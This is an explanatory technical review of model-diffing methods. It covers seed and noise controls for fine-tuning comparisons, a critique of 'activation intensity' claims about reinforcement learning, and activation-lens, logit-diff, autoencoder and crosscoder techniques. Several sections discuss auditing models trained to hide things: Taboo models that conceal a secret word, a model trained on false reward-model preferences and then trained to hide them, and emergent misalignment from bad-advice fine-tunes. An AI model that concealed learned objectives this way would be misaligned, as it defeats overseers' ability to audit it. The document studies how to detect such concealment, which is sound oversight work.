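Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on medical text and finds that its mean absolute activation has risen by 12%. The researcher then trains eight controls with the same method, learning rate and number of steps, each on a different set of unrelated text. Their activations rise by 5, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12 and 15%, with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of about 3%. The medical model's rise is only 2 points above the average, or two thirds of a standard deviation, and two of the eight controls rose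 at least as much. The 12% rise is real, but most of it would have appeared whatever the text was about, so it is almost no evidence of an effect specific to medical text.

A rise of 20% would be much better evidence, since it is more than three standard deviations above the average. But with only eight controls, the result can't be very certain without further assumptions. If the medical model were no different from the controls, it would still have a one in nine chance of showing the largest rise. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes 19 controls.

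Chen, Le and colleagues applied similar reasoning to repeated runs on the same data, using the distance described above. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on function calling with SFT, DPO and GRPO, and repeated each method with different random seeds. The SFT runs used 900 examples and the DPO runs used 398 pairs of answers. Both used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, while the GRPO runs changed all the weights.

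| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Distance between repeated runs | Distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

Two SFT runs that differ only in their seed are more than half as far apart as either is from the original model, so a detailed list of what one run changed would include many changes that a second run wouldn't reproduce. The overall effect of SFT is still distinguishable from the variation between seeds, because every run is further from the original than any two runs are from each other. The same pattern appears in Llama-3.1-8B. For DPO and GRPO, the distances between runs overlap with the distances to the original, but all the runs could still share a real change that is too small to distinguish from the differences between them.

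They also proved a limit on the statistical evidence such comparisons can provide. If training changed the model no more than repeated runs differ from one another, the original model would look like one more run. Any of the k + 1 models could then just as easily be the outlier, so the lowest p-value k runs can give is 1/(k + 1), however large the effect is. With four runs, that is 1/5. They later trained 20 SFT runs, and all 20 differed from the original model by more than the variation between runs, which gives a p-value of 1/21.

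Repeated seeds show whether a change is reproducible, but not whether the content of the data caused it, because every run learned from the same examples. Testing that requires controls trained on other data, like the eight in the medical example. Similarly, SFT moved the model further than DPO in the same number of steps, but its learning rate was ten times as high, so the comparison can't show whether the training method caused the difference.

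Matching a control to the fine-tune is hard. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares weight changes from alignment training with those from training on other data, and calls these matched controls the real test. Each control matched either the number of training tokens or the number of steps, but none matched both, and the two kinds of control gave different results when the training data was code.

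Random noise takes less compute than a control fine-tune but tends to make any real change look special. In the same study, even the difference between two unrelated trained models looked structured next to a random matrix. Random directions in activation space have a related problem. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* points out that later layers may hardly respond to them, so its baseline instead uses differences between the base model's own activations at two random tokens, directions that later layers are more likely to use.

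Behaviour also varies more between training runs than the usual error bars suggest. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 questions with a sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. Repeating the same training recipe with different seeds produced roughly twice as much variation.

Even using different hardware for the original and fine-tuned models can create a difference. Chen, Le and colleagues originally found that zero, two and four of their four DPO runs stood out after 12, 29 and 60 steps, and took this as a sign that the effect grew with training. But they had processed the original model on one type of GPU and most of the fine-tuned models on another, which alone shifted the results by about as much as changing the seed. When they recomputed everything on one type, the counts became three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim.

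### Activation intensity after reinforcement learning

Each of these choices affects the conclusion by Zhang and colleagues that online reinforcement learning raises "activation intensity". They treat a model as a graph in which each block's output reaches every later block through the residual stream, and they call each of these connections an edge. The direct way to measure an edge's importance is to subtract the output O from the stream H at the receiving end and see how the loss L changes, but this takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the changes from one forward and one backward pass:

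score of the edge from O to H = −⟨∇_H L, O⟩

The gradient ∇_H L measures how the loss responds to small changes in H, and the angle brackets denote a dot product, summed over coordinates and tokens. Activation intensity is the average absolute score over all edges and all sampled solutions. The score is a linear estimate of how removing the output would change the loss, so it can be wrong where the loss is nonlinear. Activation patching would directly measure the effect of replacing the output.

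Despite its name, activation intensity estimates how much the loss would change if an output were removed, not how large the output is. For an output of (3, 4), which has length 5, a gradient of (0.02, 0) gives a score of −0.06, meaning that removing the output should lower the loss by 0.06. A gradient of (0.04, −0.03) gives the same output a score of 0. A global rescaling of the activations leaves the score unchanged.

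At the final normalisation, the scores of the token's starting vector and all block outputs must add up to 0, which also makes "intensity" hard to interpret. These vectors sum to the stream H, and lengthening H at that point doesn't change the loss, so ⟨∇_H L, H⟩ must be 0. The average absolute score can therefore rise only if the contributions that lower the loss and those that raise it grow together. A higher average could mean that the blocks increasingly offset each other.

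Zhang and colleagues compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters:

- DeepSeek-Math, an instruction-tuned mathematics model, before and after GRPO
- Mistral-7B, after SFT on mathematics and then after PPO
- Distilled-Qwen, a model trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, before and after GRPO
- Qwen2.5-7B, after SFT on mathematics and then after DPO

Each model solved problems from MATH (competition mathematics), College Math and GSM8K. The loss is the average of −log p over the opening tokens of the model's own solution, where p is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. The cutoff α sets the number of opening tokens as a fraction of the average solution length. The table gives the scores before and after training, multiplied by 10,000, for α = 0.1.

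| Pair | MATH | College Math | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | 11.0 → 13.1 (+19%) | 12.4 → 12.1 (−2%) | 14.3 → 15.0 (+5%) |
| Mistral, PPO | 6.76 → 7.71 (+14%) | 8.23 → 9.06 (+10%) | 5.90 → 6.59 (+12%) |
| Distilled-Qwen, GRPO | 4.51 → 5.59 (+24%) | 5.15 → 5.76 (+12%) | 6.71 → 7.72 (+15%) |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | 6.95 → 6.90 (−1%) | 8.11 → 8.10 (0%) | 11.3 → 11.3 (0%) |

Across all cutoffs, intensity rose in 26 of the 30 comparisons for PPO and GRPO. All four exceptions came from DeepSeek-Math. With DPO, intensity rose in three comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, and no change exceeded 5%.

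Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training solutions. SFT uses a fixed set of solutions, while online reinforcement learning lets the model explore its own. They argue that this exploration activates pathways that SFT had left dormant, and that DPO does this to a lesser extent because it learns from stored pairs of answers.

### Other explanations for the rise

The gradient depends on how confident a model is. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token, so it approaches 0 as p approaches 1. A model that becomes more confident in its own words will get a lower intensity score even if its blocks produce the same outputs.

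At the shortest cutoff, α = 0.03, Mistral's intensity on MATH rose almost fourfold, from 9.47 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.61 × 10⁻⁶. This increase looks large only because the starting value is so close to zero. Both values are hundreds of times smaller than those at α = 0.1, probably because Mistral begins its solutions with set phrases that it is almost certain to use. If the probability of such a token falls from 0.9999 to 0.9996, its gradient quadruples. At α = 0.1, intensity rose by only 14%, from 6.76 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.71 × 10⁻⁴, but the absolute increase was about 36 times as large as at α = 0.03.

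Confidence doesn't necessarily explain the other increases. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's output less varied, and if the tuned models are more certain, that would lower intensity, so it rose despite this effect. The tuned models may also write solutions with more uncertain steps, which would raise intensity. Each model's average loss on its own text would show whether this bias raises or lowers intensity.

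The text itself is the larger problem, since each model solved the problems in its own words. Scoring both models on both sets of solutions would separate the two influences. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Solutions by the SFT model | Solutions by the RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the SFT model | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Score of the RL model | 6.9 | 7.7 |

The score rises from 6.8 to 7.7, or 13%, when each model is run on its own solutions. On identical text, the models differ by only 0.1 or 0.2, so most of the rise comes from what the RL model wrote. A model's predictions are usually less certain on the other model's text, which inflates its score, so it would also be useful to compare the models on solutions that neither wrote.

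Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, so they never compared a correct solution with an incorrect one. They required both solutions to be between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average length and to differ by less than half of their mean length. They also cut both to the same number of tokens, which matters because the choice of cutoff has a larger effect than the training does. For DeepSeek-Math on MATH, intensity before reinforcement learning was four times as high at α = 0.03 as at α = 0.5.

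These precautions make the solutions similar in length but not in wording. Solutions of 160 and 240 tokens would both pass the filter, and the same cutoff would cover a different share of each. Keeping only questions that both models solve also excludes those the model learned to solve through reinforcement learning. The rise may still be related to better performance, but Zhang and colleagues measured it only on problems where the model had not improved.

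DeepSeek-Math also shows that the effect can depend on the dataset. Its reinforcement learning used problems from GSM8K and MATH, and its intensity rose in seven of eight comparisons on those datasets but fell in three of four on College Math. This could mean that the increase is partly specific to familiar kinds of problem. However, Mistral's reinforcement learning used the same two sources, and its intensity rose on College Math at every cutoff.

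The contrast with DPO is based on a single pair, so the algorithm, the starting model or the training data could explain it. Architecture alone probably doesn't explain it, because Distilled-Qwen is also based on Qwen2.5 and its intensity rose with GRPO. Training the same SFT checkpoint with PPO, GRPO and DPO on the same problems would be a much stronger test.

A further control would continue SFT from that checkpoint for a similar amount of training. Without it, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning raises intensity or whether any additional training on mathematics does. The Mistral rise on GSM8K is 12%, coincidentally the same as in the medical example. If continued SFT typically raised intensity by 10%, give or take 3%, little of that 12% would be due to reinforcement learning. Chen, Le and colleagues similarly criticize this whole line of research, including the study by Zhang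 and colleagues, because each difference comes from a single training run, with no measure of how much repeated runs would vary.

### Changing the sampling temperature

Zhang and colleagues tried to show that the internal changes help cause the better performance. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures. They expected the higher temperature to disrupt useful exploration because it makes the model's choice of words more random. At a temperature of 0.6, accuracy reached 51.2% and intensity rose clearly, peaking around step 120. At 1.0, accuracy levelled off around 36.5% and intensity peaked lower.

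This is better evidence than the comparison between model pairs, because the starting model, algorithm and problems stayed the same. The high-temperature run is a partial control, since it suggests that GRPO steps alone don't produce the full rise. But temperature affects everything the model learns, so it could have changed both accuracy and intensity without one causing the other. A test of whether intensity affects accuracy would have to change the internal pathways directly and keep the training the same.

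Two details weaken the result further. Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from the models learning to finish within the limit, which would also change the text used to compute the score. They also focused on the training steps where each model improved most (60–120 for one, 40–100 for the other) and marked each measure's most extreme value there in the expected direction. Selecting values this way will often make a fluctuating measure appear to support a hypothesis.

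### A partial replication

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) repeats the finding in its survey of earlier research without testing it. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) check it more directly in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and logic, using GRPO with and without a penalty for drifting from the base model. They also trained a version of each with an extra loss term that discourages different tasks from depending on the same components. Intensity rose in all four trained models in each of the three subjects, for a total of 12 comparisons.

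The rise therefore isn't limited to mathematics or to the original four pairs. However, Zhang and colleagues started from models that had already been through SFT or distillation. Tan and colleagues compared their models with the pretrained model, so their result covers all training since pretraining and can't show what reinforcement learning adds after SFT. They also used one training seed and no SFT control, and each model again processed its own solutions.

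Zhang and colleagues also claimed that activation patterns become more diverse, but this did not replicate consistently. They measured diversity as the entropy of a histogram of absolute edge scores, which is high when the scores spread over many bins. In the new experiment, GRPO without the penalty lowered this entropy from 0.271 to 0.008 on mathematics and from 0.255 to 0.015 on code, but barely changed it on logic.

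The measure itself may explain the instability. An entropy of 0.271 means that more than 90% of the scores fall into one bin, and 0.008 means about 99.9% do. If the bins are equally wide and extend up to the largest score, a few edges with extreme scores can stretch the range and push almost all the other scores into the lowest bin. A handful of edges could then cause a large change in entropy.

Studies that compare SFT with reinforcement learning suggest instead that SFT changes the model more. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that SFT quickly established its own features, while reinforcement learning added few new ones and changed them gradually. According to *Many Biases, One Circuit*, that study used the same base model and identical data for both methods. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that, at peak performance on a new task,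 reinforcement learning had preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit than SFT had. These results are compatible with a rise in intensity, because existing pathways could get higher scores without new ones forming, but they make the rise weaker evidence of extensive internal change.

The models that Tan and colleagues trained without the penalty can also be used to test whether higher intensity goes with better performance. The table gives the rise in intensity over the pretrained model and the share of problems solved on a single attempt.

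| Subject | GRPO: intensity | GRPO: solved | GRPO with the extra term: intensity | GRPO with the extra term: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | +73% | 57.5% | +40% | 57.7% |
| Code (MBPP) | +97% | 47.6% | +5% | 50.6% |
| Logic (Logic-graph) | +65% | 25.0% | +20% | 26.1% |

On all three benchmarks, the model with the smaller rise in intensity performed at least as well. The contrast is clearest on code, where the pretrained model solved 42.3% of the problems. Plain GRPO raised intensity by 97% and accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while GRPO with the extra term raised intensity by 5% and accuracy by 8.3 points. The differences in accuracy are small and come from one training run each, but they provide no evidence that a larger rise in intensity brings a larger gain in ability.

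## What activation differences do reveal after narrow fine-tuning

A score such as activation intensity compares two models with one number and discards the direction in which the activations moved. Researchers who keep the direction can use the difference to find out what a model was trained for, even on text unrelated to the training. The best evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where Minder, Dumas and colleagues present a method called the Activation Difference Lens.

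They tested it on 33 models with known, narrow training, built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F.
- Six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, which also made them misbehave on other subjects (an effect called emergent misalignment).
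- Six were Taboo models, trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it.
- One had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone.

### From a difference to a list of words

The method has four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts. Record the residual stream in the middle layer at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the texts separately for each position. This gives five mean differences.
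3. Turn each mean difference into a list of tokens with two existing tools. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to it, as if it came from the last layer. Patchscope inserts it into the fine-tuned model while the model reads a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. The mean difference replaces the question mark's activation, and the tokens the model then predicts are the reading.
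4. Steer the fine-tuned model with the mean difference at every token while it answers ordinary chat prompts.

Patchscope gave better readings than the logit lens. At the best position, 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and the type of training. For the cat model, the relevant tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began with a "cozy cat coffee". Steered text was also much closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered text, as measured by a separate embedding model.

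They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of each fine-tune. The agent could also make a few queries, each sending one prompt to both models. For comparison, another agent got no lens results but could make up to 50 queries. A grader given the correct answer scored each guess from 1 to 5. A score of 2 required roughly the right subject, and a score of 4 required specifics. The table gives the share of models that reached each score. Its results for a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, come from a single run.

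| | GPT-5, score 2+ | GPT-5, score 4+ | GPT-5 Chat, score 2+ | GPT-5 Chat, score 4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens and 5 queries | 91% | 30% | 97% | 60% |
| Lens only | 82% | 24% | 94% | 39% |
| 50 queries only | 39% | 1% | 12% | 6% |

With GPT-5, the lens made the agent more than twice as successful on the broad subject and, before rounding, over 30 times as successful on details. The ratio for details is unstable because its denominator is close to zero. With GPT-5 Chat, that ratio was 10. The advantage is still large in both cases, and the agent hardly needed to query the models.

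### Why a mean works where a norm fails

Averaging activation differences across texts keeps the component they share and shrinks the components that vary. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same component of length 3 at some position on every text, plus a component of length 30 in an independent random direction for each text. Suppose also that a control fine-tune adds only the random kind of component, with length 31.

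| | Typical norm of one difference | Norm of the mean over 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune with a consistent component | 30.1 | 3.01 |
| Control | 31 | 0.31 |

Averaging the activation differences over 10,000 samples shrinks the random part of the mean by a factor of √10,000, or 100. The control has the larger average norm, but the fine-tune that learned something consistent has a mean difference almost ten times as long as the control's.

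Averaging does not remove consistent drift. If fine-tuning only lengthened every vector by the same percentage, the mean difference would point the same way as the original model's mean activation. Patchscope would produce the same tokens for both, because Minder and colleagues rescale whatever they insert. To rule this out, they also read each model's average activations on their own. Those averages generally produced far fewer relevant tokens than the difference did, so a change of scale cannot explain the result.

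Comparison with the same baseline showed that one result was misleading. One fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B had learned false facts about comments in computer code, and its readings contained many programming words. But the original model's average activation at the first token also produced programming words, so the researchers left the fine-tuned version out of the summary of token relevance.

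The 33 models also provide a kind of control fine-tune. Each of four original models was trained separately on the same five sets of false facts, with about 40,000 documents per set. An effect of the training recipe alone should look similar in all five of a model's runs. The readings instead followed the subject of the documents, which is good evidence for premise 4, that the difference comes from what the training taught.

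### Removing the direction

Readable words don't prove that the model uses the direction, so Minder and colleagues also removed it. Let m be the mean difference, and b and t the original and fine-tuned models' activations for one token. They replaced t with

t − [(t − b)·m / ‖m‖²] m

The edit sets the fine-tuned model's activation along m back to the original model's value and leaves everything perpendicular to m unchanged. If t − b, the fine-tuned activation minus the original, is (3, 4) and m points along the first axis, the edit removes the 3 and keeps the 4.

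The experiment used three small models trained on false facts. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three, so the direction helped the models predict those documents. The increase was clearly larger than for 64 control directions made from pairs of random tokens.

On ordinary web text, removing the direction lowered the loss of the Qwen and Llama models, because a constant push towards the subject of their fine-tuning had made them slightly worse at predicting unrelated text. Minder and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so a model could reduce its training loss by representing that subject all the time. The Gemma model's loss on web text rose slightly, but about as much as it did with the control directions. Its activations had moved so far from the original model's that restoring almost any direction disrupted it.

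### Whether the size added anything

The readings depend on the direction of the mean difference, not its length. Before inserting it or steering with it, Minder and colleagues scale it to the average norm of the fine-tuned model's activations in that layer, so mean differences of length 1 and length 100 give the same results if they point the same way. They then search for a useful strength. For Patchscope, a language model picks the strength that gives the most coherent set of tokens, and for steering, they look for the highest strength at which the text stays coherent. The ablation also depends only on the direction of m, because multiplying m by any number cancels out of the formula. The amount it removes on each token is the actual difference between the models along m.

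Size did play a part in the discovery. While analysing activation differences on unrelated text, the researchers noticed that a single direction dominated, mostly because the difference at the first token had a very large norm. The first token is usually an attention sink, so the size probably reflected the token's position more than the subject of the training. Averaging each position separately keeps this token from dominating the other four. The average norm used for rescaling excludes the first three tokens for the same reason.

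Ranking layers by the size of their activation differences would not have identified the best layer for every purpose. Minder and colleagues compared layers at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth of two models. The token lists were most relevant in the last layer, where activation differences also tend to be largest, but steering worked best with the middle layer and got worse in later layers.

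The length may still help detect noise. In the example above, rescaling would stretch the control's random mean from length 0.31 to the length of the real mean, and a language model searching for coherent tokens might find some in it. Recomputing the average on a second set of texts would show whether the direction is stable.

A more direct way to weigh a difference is to estimate its effect on later layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adapts the method to do this. The logit lens assumes that a direction in a middle layer has the same meaning at the output, although later layers can transform it. The adapted version multiplies the mean difference by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer changes the final residual stream in the original model. If J shrinks one direction to a tenth of its length and preserves the length of another, a difference of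 length 10 along the first and a difference of length 1 along the second produce changes of the same estimated size at the output. The estimate is linear, so it is less reliable for large differences.

### A faint trace after substantial learning

If the trace comes from overfitting to uniform data, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web texts into a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one web text for every ten documents made the trace much weaker. With one web text per document, no agent averaged a score above 2. With two, steering with the mean difference hardly moved the output towards the fine-tuning data.

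Llama 3.2 1B's belief in the false facts weakened along with the trace in its activation differences, so the fainter trace partly reflected less learning. Belief fell much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. In models trained on the most diluted data, removing the mean difference still had about half its original effect on the loss for the false documents.

In models trained on bad advice, mixing unrelated chats into the training data weakened the trace, but the models still gave misaligned answers. The subject of the advice affected the rate of misalignment far more than the mixing did. An auditor who took the weaker trace to mean less misalignment would have been wrong.

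Ordinary chat training changes how a model responds to almost every request, yet the lens showed no clear trace of it in three pairs of base and chat models. The only apparent exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, and their link to chat training is uncertain. Training vision-language models on food, biomedical or satellite images left weak traces, but the agent with only the lens results still did better than the agent with 50 queries.

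So a clear reading is good evidence of what narrow training taught, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that little changed. Success on these 33 models also doesn't show that a method would work well on a typical commercial model, whose training covers many subjects. The same caution applies to other methods tested on similar models, including *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which found relevant latents in all ten narrow fine-tunes it examined.

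### Comparing the outputs instead

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, skip the activations and compare the two models' logits. For a token v after some text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = fine-tuned model's logit − original model's logit

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then count how often each token appears across the lists. The count uses only the tokens' ranking, so a position where all logits changed by large amounts counts no more than any other. A token whose logit rises a little in many contexts can therefore reach the top even if the model would almost never write it.

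In a Qwen model trained on false facts about cakes, this method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and gave the agent better scores at every mixture, from no web text to two web texts per document. The models' outputs therefore still contained traces of the subject after the mean activation difference had become hard to read. However, the comparison covers only one model family and uses the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which is weaker than Patchscope.

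A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. One claim was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". In 14.9% of contexts, "Kotlin" was among the 100 tokens that rose most.

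Some of the matches are loose, such as "Tech" for a claim about technology discussions and "math" for one about mathematics answers. With 52 claims that range from chemistry to poetry, some common words would match by chance. Running the same count on an unrelated fine-tune would show how many. The most frequent tokens, variants of "AI", do fit the theme that all the claims share.

The choice of text also affected these results. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a claim about probabilities. Web text had produced neither match.

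When a model has learned several things, a single list mixes them together, so Kocher and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words and another mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. That difference is real, but it reflects the format of the data rather than the facts the researchers wanted to teach. Mixing in web text had a similar side effect, often raising the logits of pornographic and vulgar words.

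### Putting a difference into words

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in prose instead of producing a list of tokens. One language model turns the activation into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Developers train the two models together and reward accurate reconstruction, so no one has to label what each activation means.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied existing autoencoders for four models to activation differences. The autoencoders had only processed whole activations, so the researchers first tested whether adding and subtracting activations changed the autoencoders' descriptions in the corresponding way. For analogies of the form "king − man + woman", the expected answer appeared in 80–87% of descriptions when they used the activations at the words themselves. The subtracted word almost never appeared. This gives some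 reason to expect that an autoencoder given the difference between two models' activations will describe what distinguishes them.

They then described the differences for the 20 Taboo versions of each model, using prompts that never mentioned the secret word. The word appeared in the descriptions for most of these models. The positions that worked best came before the user's message, in the chat template and the system prompt. Since a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, the activations at these positions are the same for every user prompt, and an auditor can read them before the fine-tuned model has written anything.

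Some of the hits were false, because the autoencoders often produced "book", and to a lesser extent "song", whichever Taboo model they described. If "book" appears for all 20 models, it will be correct only for the one whose secret word is "book". Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each description with those for other fine-tunes before interpreting it. They also recommend checking several positions, because a word missing at one often appears at another.

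The descriptions also leave out size, because every vector is first rescaled to the same length. A larger shift did not reliably make the secret word easier to recover. On neutral prompts, fine-tuning moved the activations of Llama-3.3-70B furthest relative to the usual variation between prompts (0.177, compared with 0.101 for Gemma-3-27B), but recovery at the best position was higher for Gemma-3-27B. Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest shift, at 0.088, but did better than Gemma-3-12B. This comparison is rough because it covers only four models, each with a separate autoencoder.

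On three models trained to give bad advice, the Activation Difference Lens still did best. An agent using it averaged 3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), 2.67 for the autoencoder, and 1.80 for an agent with five queries and no access to activations. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to open with a label for the type of text, such as a blog article, and the agent often mistook the label for the main finding.

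Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the autoencoders further on activation differences, rewarding them for producing the right word on six Taboo models and on analogies. On seven Taboo models with new words, the share of descriptions containing the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. For Qwen, the rates for other models' secret words mostly stayed below 2%, so the autoencoder had not simply learned to guess more nouns.

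## Crosscoders: a shared dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once, so it can give an entry to a direction that only the fine-tuned model uses, unlike an SAE trained on the original model alone. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the method as preliminary work in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard tool for model diffing.

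### One set of latents, two reconstructions

A crosscoder for two models works in three steps:

1. Both models read the same text. Let b and t again be the base and fine-tuned activations for one token at one layer.
2. The encoder computes a single activation for each latent j from both vectors: zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ,base · b + eⱼ,tuned · t + biasⱼ).
3. The decoder rebuilds each model's activation from the same zⱼ, but with a separate direction for each model: b̂ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ,base + bias_base and t̂ = Σ zⱼ dⱼ,tuned + bias_tuned.

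Training minimises

loss = ‖b − b̂‖² + ‖t − t̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,tuned‖)

The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction. The last term is an L1 penalty, with strength λ, that favours small latent activations and short decoder vectors.

Suppose a latent for refusals has an activation of 2 on some token, and its decoder vector has length 1.5 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base model. The latent adds a component of length 3 to the reconstruction of the fine-tuned model's activations and nothing to the reconstruction of the base model's.

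Penalizing the sum of the two norms encourages latents like this one. An alternative is to penalize the norm of the two decoder vectors concatenated, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_tuned‖²). If the vectors have norms 5 and 0.1, removing the shorter one lowers the sum by 0.1 but the joint norm by only 0.001. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes a short vector towards zero much more strongly than penalizing the joint norm would.

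### Decoder norms as a measure of what changed

To find out which latents belong to which model, Lindsey and colleagues compared the norms of each latent's two decoder vectors. Later studies write this relative decoder norm in two ways:

R = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_tuned‖ + ‖d_base‖)

Δ_norm = ½ (1 + (‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_tuned‖, ‖d_base‖))

R and Δ_norm both equal 0.5 if the norms match and 1 if the base vector has length zero. They differ between those points, so a cutoff set for one can't be reused for the other. If the base vector is a fifth as long as the fine-tuned one, R is 0.83 and Δ_norm is 0.9.

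Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those shared by both models, those specific to Claude 3 Sonnet, and those specific to the base model. Each model-specific group had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, most of which the team could not readily interpret.

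*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model.

The relative norm again compares magnitudes, but of learned decoder vectors instead of raw activations. Both reconstructions use the same zⱼ, so if the fine-tuned model's activations are all 10% longer, its decoder vectors must also be 10% longer, and the Δ_norm of every shared latent moves from 0.5 to about 0.55. The relative norm also ignores direction. If a latent's decoder vector is (3, 0) in one model and (0, 3) in the other, the latent counts as perfectly shared even though the two vectors are perpendicular. In the Sonnet comparison, a few thousand shared latents had decoder vectors with very low or even negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that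 the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.

### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty can give a concept a base decoder vector of length zero, making the concept look absent from the base model when it is there. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this can happen.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has length 5 in the chat model and length 2 in the base model. Set the latent's activation to 1 and λ to 4, and let n be the length of the decoder vector in one model. That model's part of the loss is

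(true length − n)² + 4n

which is lowest when n is the true length minus 2, or at 0 if the true length is less than 2. The chat vector therefore shrinks from 5 to 3, and the base vector shrinks from 2 to 0. The true lengths give a Δ_norm of 0.8, but the trained crosscoder gives 1. Everything the base model had of this concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

When a concept is weak, a small difference in scale is enough to make it seem to exist only in the chat model, even though both models share it. If the true lengths are 2.1 in the chat model and 1.9 in the base, a gap of about 10%, the trained lengths are 0.1 and 0.

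### Latent decoupling

The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty does not depend on how many latents are active. Suppose a concept has length 5 and points the same way in both models. Among 100 tokens, it is present in both models on 80, only in the chat model on 10 and only in the base model on 10. A crosscoder can describe this perfectly in two ways.

| | Three latents | Two latents |
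|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | one shared, one base-only, one chat-only | one base-only, one chat-only |
| L1 penalty divided by λ | 80 × 10 + 10 × 5 + 10 × 5 = 900 | 90 × 5 + 90 × 5 = 900 |
| Active latents, added up over tokens | 100 | 180 |

Both dictionaries have the same loss, so L1 training does not favor the one with three latents, even though it is more informative. In the two-latent dictionary, the "chat-only" latent is active on 90 tokens, and on 80 of them the base model represents the same concept in the same direction.

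Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, each made up of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

### Latent scaling

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues ask how much of a latent's chat direction d is present in each model's actual activations. For each model, they find the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations hᵢ over all tokens i:

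β = argmin Σ ‖β zᵢ d − hᵢ‖² = Σ zᵢ (d · hᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σ zᵢ²)

This is the same kind of least-squares fit used to find the factor c that matches the scale of two models. The ratio ν = β_base / β_chat should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for a concept that the two models fully share.

In the shrinkage example, d has length 3, so β is 2/3 for the base model and 5/3 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.4, which matches the true ratio of 2 to 5. In the decoupling example, β is 80/90 for the base model and 1 for the chat model, so ν is 0.89. Neither latent is specific to the chat model, though both have a base decoder norm of exactly zero.

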